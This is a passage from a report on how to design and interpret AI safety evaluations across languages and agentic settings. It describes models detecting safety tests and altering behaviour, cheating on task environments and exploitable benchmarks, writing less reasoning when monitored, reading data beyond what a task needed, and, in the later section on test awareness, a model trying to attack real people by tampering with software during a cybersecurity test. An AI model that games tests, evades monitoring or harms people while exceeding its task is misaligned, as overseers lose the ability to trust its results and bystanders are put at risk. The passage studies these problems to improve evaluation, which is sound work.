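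Testing agents can be expensive, even to answer a single question. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measured the effect of only one added line on the newest Claude model because of the cost. Building realistic environments also takes skilled work, because an evaluator needs websites, records and software that respond sensibly to whatever the agent does, and a reliable way to tell afterwards what it did.

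Testing in more languages requires people to check the translations. In the example, four subjects with 200 harmful requests each make 800 requests, and adding a harmless counterpart to each makes 1,600. Translating these into seven other languages produces 11,200 texts. If a native speaker takes five minutes to check each one, the checking takes more than 930 hours and costs over $18,000 at $20 an hour. Running the pairwise test with the harmless requests included costs about $110.

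Pairwise testing doesn't reduce this work, because it still combines every language with every subject and so needs all 11,200 translations. To save reviewers' time, an evaluator has to use fewer requests, subjects or languages.

Some tests are also hard to extend to more languages even when money is available. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, discusses tests for risks from cyberattacks and from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These tests require native speakers who also know the technical field, and many languages have few such people. Export controls can restrict who may see the prompts, and sending them to outside translators or translation services increases the risk that dangerous details will leak.

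*AIR-BENCH Live* avoids most of these costs by having one language model translate its prompts and another check that the meaning is preserved. This makes new languages cheap to add, but the two models may miss the same errors, particularly in languages that neither handles well.

### Designing the test

To measure transfer, an evaluation should use matched requests. If the Swahili requests concern weapons and the English ones concern fraud, a difference in refusal rates may have nothing to do with language. Matched requests show whether a refusal carries over, but translated requests miss harms that have no English equivalent. The Frontier Model Forum therefore recommends prompts that native speakers write from scratch, which can reveal dangers that nobody thought to test in English.

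Each harmful request also needs a closely matched harmless request in the same setting. Otherwise, a model could get a perfect score by refusing everything or never using its tools.

Harmless requests can also expose problems in the scoring. Cartagena and Teixeira's program flagged a forbidden call in 3.8% of runs with legitimate requests overall, and in 14.2% of DeepSeek's. In one case, DeepSeek had to check a single setting but then read the entire configuration. The program may have been too strict, or DeepSeek may have read unneeded data that it should have left alone.

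Native speakers should check the scoring as well as the prompts. In a joint test led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute and described by the Frontier Model Forum, judge models disagreed substantially with human experts in several languages, most of all in Japanese and Telugu. Japanese has plenty of text on the web, so evaluators cannot assume a judge model is reliable in every high-resource language.

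For agents, the score has to cover actions as well as words, because an agent may make a forbidden tool call and then refuse in its final message. The evaluator should also test the model with and without the product's filters. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a failure outside English could come from the model, the filters or both, and that the remedy depends on the cause. A perfect score with filters on, like those of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 in *AIR-BENCH Live*, may be no evidence that the model itself is safe.

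Finally, the report should give the failure rate in the worst setting as well as the average. If a model fails 1% of the time in 479 of 480 combinations and 50% of the time in the other, its average failure rate is 1.1%, but an attacker who finds that combination will succeed half the time.

However, the worst result out of hundreds will usually look worse than it is. Suppose the true failure rate is 2% in all 480 combinations. With 200 independent runs in each, there is a 97% chance that at least one combination will show a rate of 5% or more. The evaluator should therefore test the worst few combinations again with new requests, and report the results of the second test.

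### When can a cheap test replace an expensive one?

Grading responses with a judge model costs less than hiring a native speaker to do it, and testing a single request costs less than testing a long conversation. Whether the cheaper test is good enough depends on how closely its results follow those of the more expensive one.

Results on cheap tests often predict results on expensive ones only loosely. In the tests with Chinese adolescents' messages, several models ranked differently on single messages than in conversations, and Kimi K2.6's perfect score on prepared agent sessions did not carry over to live ones. If a model fails a cheap test often, it makes sense to fix it before spending more on testing, but a model that fails rarely still needs the expensive test.

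Evaluators can also combine the two. They run the cheap test on everything and the expensive test on a random sample, then use the sample to correct the overall result:

corrected rate = cheap rate on everything + (expensive rate − cheap rate) on the sample

Suppose a judge model labels 6% of 8,000 replies harmful. Native speakers then check a random 400 of them and label 32 harmful (8%), while the judge had labelled 22 (5.5%). The corrected rate is 6% + (8% − 5.5%) = 8.5%. If the judge missed 12 harmful replies in that sample and wrongly flagged two harmless ones, the margin of error is about 1.9 percentage points. With the native speakers' 400 labels alone, it would be about 2.7 points.

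The correction works only for the population that the sample represents. A judge may miss more harm in Telugu than in French, so each language needs its own sample. Evaluators must also repeat the comparison for each new model, because its developer may have improved its results on the cheap test without improving the behaviour that the expensive test measures.

### What developers and governments do

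Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers subjects including dangerous capabilities, harmful requests, user wellbeing and bias. It reports a general test in seven languages and a coding test with tools, but the two use different requests. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the successor card, from November, has a similar division, with separate chapters on harmlessness and the safety of agents. Separate tests can show whether a new model improves on an old one in each area, but only matched requests can show how many of a model's refusals in chat persist when it has tools.

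OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests for known risks with monitoring during training and internal use, simulations of how people will use a model, and audits that look for failures. The fixed tests allow comparisons over time, while the other methods can find problems in settings that nobody chose in advance.

National institutes have tested more languages together than most could test alone. Singapore ran a joint test with public bodies from Kenya, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Canada, the UK, France and the EU, according to the Frontier Model Forum. The test used more than 6,000 prompts in ten languages across five categories of harm. Protection against jailbreaks was consistently the weakest, especially outside English. A later joint exercise tested agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks.

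Some public tests cover one narrow area across a broad range of settings. In June 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published RealityTest, which checks whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when users ask. It covers five languages in both text and speech, and draws on how real users ask the question.

The Frontier Model Forum notes that most multilingual safety benchmarks cover between 10 and 20 languages, out of more than 7,000 worldwide. It proposes three tiers:

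- full testing for priority languages, chosen by factors such as the number of speakers and the presence of threat actors
- basic testing for further languages
- a minimum level of safety for low-resource languages, along with research to improve it

Jailbreak tests should cover more languages than this, because attackers can use a language that few ordinary users need. The brief also recommends testing combinations of language, culture and fluency, and reporting results separately for each language and type of harm.

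The brief focuses mainly on models that are less safe outside English. It cites the analysis by Zhang and colleagues in support, but that study also found that English was the least safe language for some models. A safety evaluation should therefore test English as well as use it as the standard for other languages.

European rules leave the choice of settings largely to developers. The safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, applies to the most advanced models. Developers who sign it agree to run rigorous evaluations in the forms of input and output that matter for each major risk, and to consider whether the results will hold outside the test. The chapter does not specify how many languages or conversation lengths they must test.

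### Training on the tested settings

Publishing a list of test settings gives developers a reason to improve safety in those settings first. This can make a model safer for many people but makes the scores less informative about all other settings. If a developer adds safety data in the eight languages of a test, good results in those eight no longer show how the model will behave in a ninth. The same problem arose with scenarios in the experiments on Claude, where training on dilemmas like those in the test improved test results more than behaviour elsewhere.

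A developer can accidentally train a model on the prompts used to test it. The Frontier Model Forum points out that most multilingual benchmarks are translations of older English ones. If a model's training data includes the English prompts, the model may also have an advantage on the translations, and this kind of contamination is hard to detect.

The best protection is to keep some settings out of both training and routine testing. An evaluator could prepare prompts in 12 languages, give developers results for eight, and use the other four only for a final check. A large difference between the two groups would suggest that improvements in the eight had not transferred to the four. Developers will react to the results of each final check, which makes the four languages a little less useful as a hidden test, so evaluators need to replace them from time to time. Fresh prompts also help, and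 *AIR-BENCH Live* has an automated process for writing them, but new prompts in the same four languages cannot show how a model behaves in a fifth.

### Models that suspect a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises the evaluation. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. In another case, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

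*Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports a finding by Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, that several Chinese models also detected safety tests and changed their responses. Kimi K2.6 scored 60% on the laboratory's measure of evaluation awareness.

A model's awareness that it is being tested matters only if it changes what the model does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) argues that Anthropic has measured this awareness much better than its effect on behaviour. In Anthropic's audits, investigators examined the internal workings of Mythos 5.2 and linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of whether this made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Without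 that information, readers cannot tell how to adjust the safety results.

A small experiment by peralice measured such an effect directly. The researcher put Claude models in an environment designed to tempt them to cheat on a task, then added one line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line lowered the rate of cheating from 34% to 7% for Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary coding benchmark with exploitable flaws, so its good results on obvious traps may not reflect how it usually behaves. The findings come from a few days' work and a single added sentence, and the researcher calls them very tentative.

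Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use. In the tests, an agent working on a long task meets a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide how to respond. All six models did worse in the tests than in real use, and the gap was largest for the models that most often stated a mistaken idea of what the test was measuring.

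To investigate the cause, Hsu and Arnesen varied what the models were told about the test. Telling them only that they were being evaluated had no significant effect. Telling them the test's true purpose raised their scores substantially, and giving them a false purpose lowered their scores. For instance, a model that treats a test as a measure of persistence might continue despite a warning that it would follow in actual use.

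These results are compatible with peralice's. The line added in that experiment stated that the benchmark measured behaviour, so Fable 5.2 may have learned what the evaluator was looking for as well as that it was being tested. The models and tasks also differed. Test awareness therefore does not bias results in one consistent direction that an evaluator could correct for.

Bad behaviour also matters when the model thought that nothing was real. During one of AISI's cybersecurity tests in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task by tampering with software they might use. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, without valid justification, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when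 asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model mentions a simulation.

Reading a model's reasoning is becoming a less reliable way to detect whether it suspects a test. 凤凰网 reports that, without writing any working, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models in AISI's tests was about six minutes. A model that can do this much without writing it down could also recognise a test without mentioning it. OpenAI found that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when they knew they were being monitored.

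Comparisons between settings can mislead if some settings look more like tests than others. A polished English request about a famous poison may resemble a benchmark prompt more than its Swahili translation does. A model that is more careful in English might then be responding to the signs of a test rather than to the language. Evaluators can check for this by telling the model in half the runs that it is being tested. This adds a fifth factor with two values to the earlier example, but 40 combinations can still cover every pair of values.

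### The case for testing less

Covering every setting equally is hard to justify when people use some settings millions of times a day and others hardly ever. A simple average over 480 combinations gives each the same weight, so it does not estimate the risk to a typical user. Testing rare combinations also leaves fewer resources for studying common or dangerous ones in depth. If a model can use tools to move money, testing payments realistically in two languages may prevent more harm than testing chat superficially in 50.

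Evaluations can follow actual use by starting from real conversations. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* identifies three weaknesses of ordinary evaluations: limited coverage, unrepresentative prompts and models that notice they are being tested. Its method takes conversations from a recent product, removes identifying details, keeps the earlier part of each conversation and has the new model write what comes next. OpenAI has also applied the method to difficult agent tasks with tools, and used it to find gaps in its other tests.

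Outside researchers don't have access to private conversations, so OpenAI also examined whether public ones could take their place. It drew about 100,000 conversations from a public collection called WildChat, had five of its models write new final replies, and compared the rates of 19 kinds of unwanted behaviour with its estimates from real use. The main worry is that people now use AI differently than they did when the older conversations took place, so those conversations may not trigger the same failures.

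Sampling by use yields few conversations from small groups. If one conversation in 10,000 is in Yoruba, a sample of 100,000 contains about ten in Yoruba, too few to detect anything but a very high failure rate. Rare failures are hard to find in any language. By the rule of three, finding no failures in 100,000 conversations is still consistent with a failure rate of three in 100,000, which would be 3,000 failures a day for a service that handles 100 million conversations daily.

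Past use is also a poor guide to deliberate misuse. An attacker can choose the weakest setting even if few people use it, and has more reason to do so once the common settings are well protected. For the gravest harms, evaluators therefore need to search widely for weak settings, even if they test most of them only briefly. For everyday harms, it is better to prioritise settings by the number of people affected, provided that languages with few speakers are guaranteed a minimum of testing. An evaluator with money for 8,000 runs might reasonably use half for a pairwise test and divide the rest between the most common settings and those where the model did worst.
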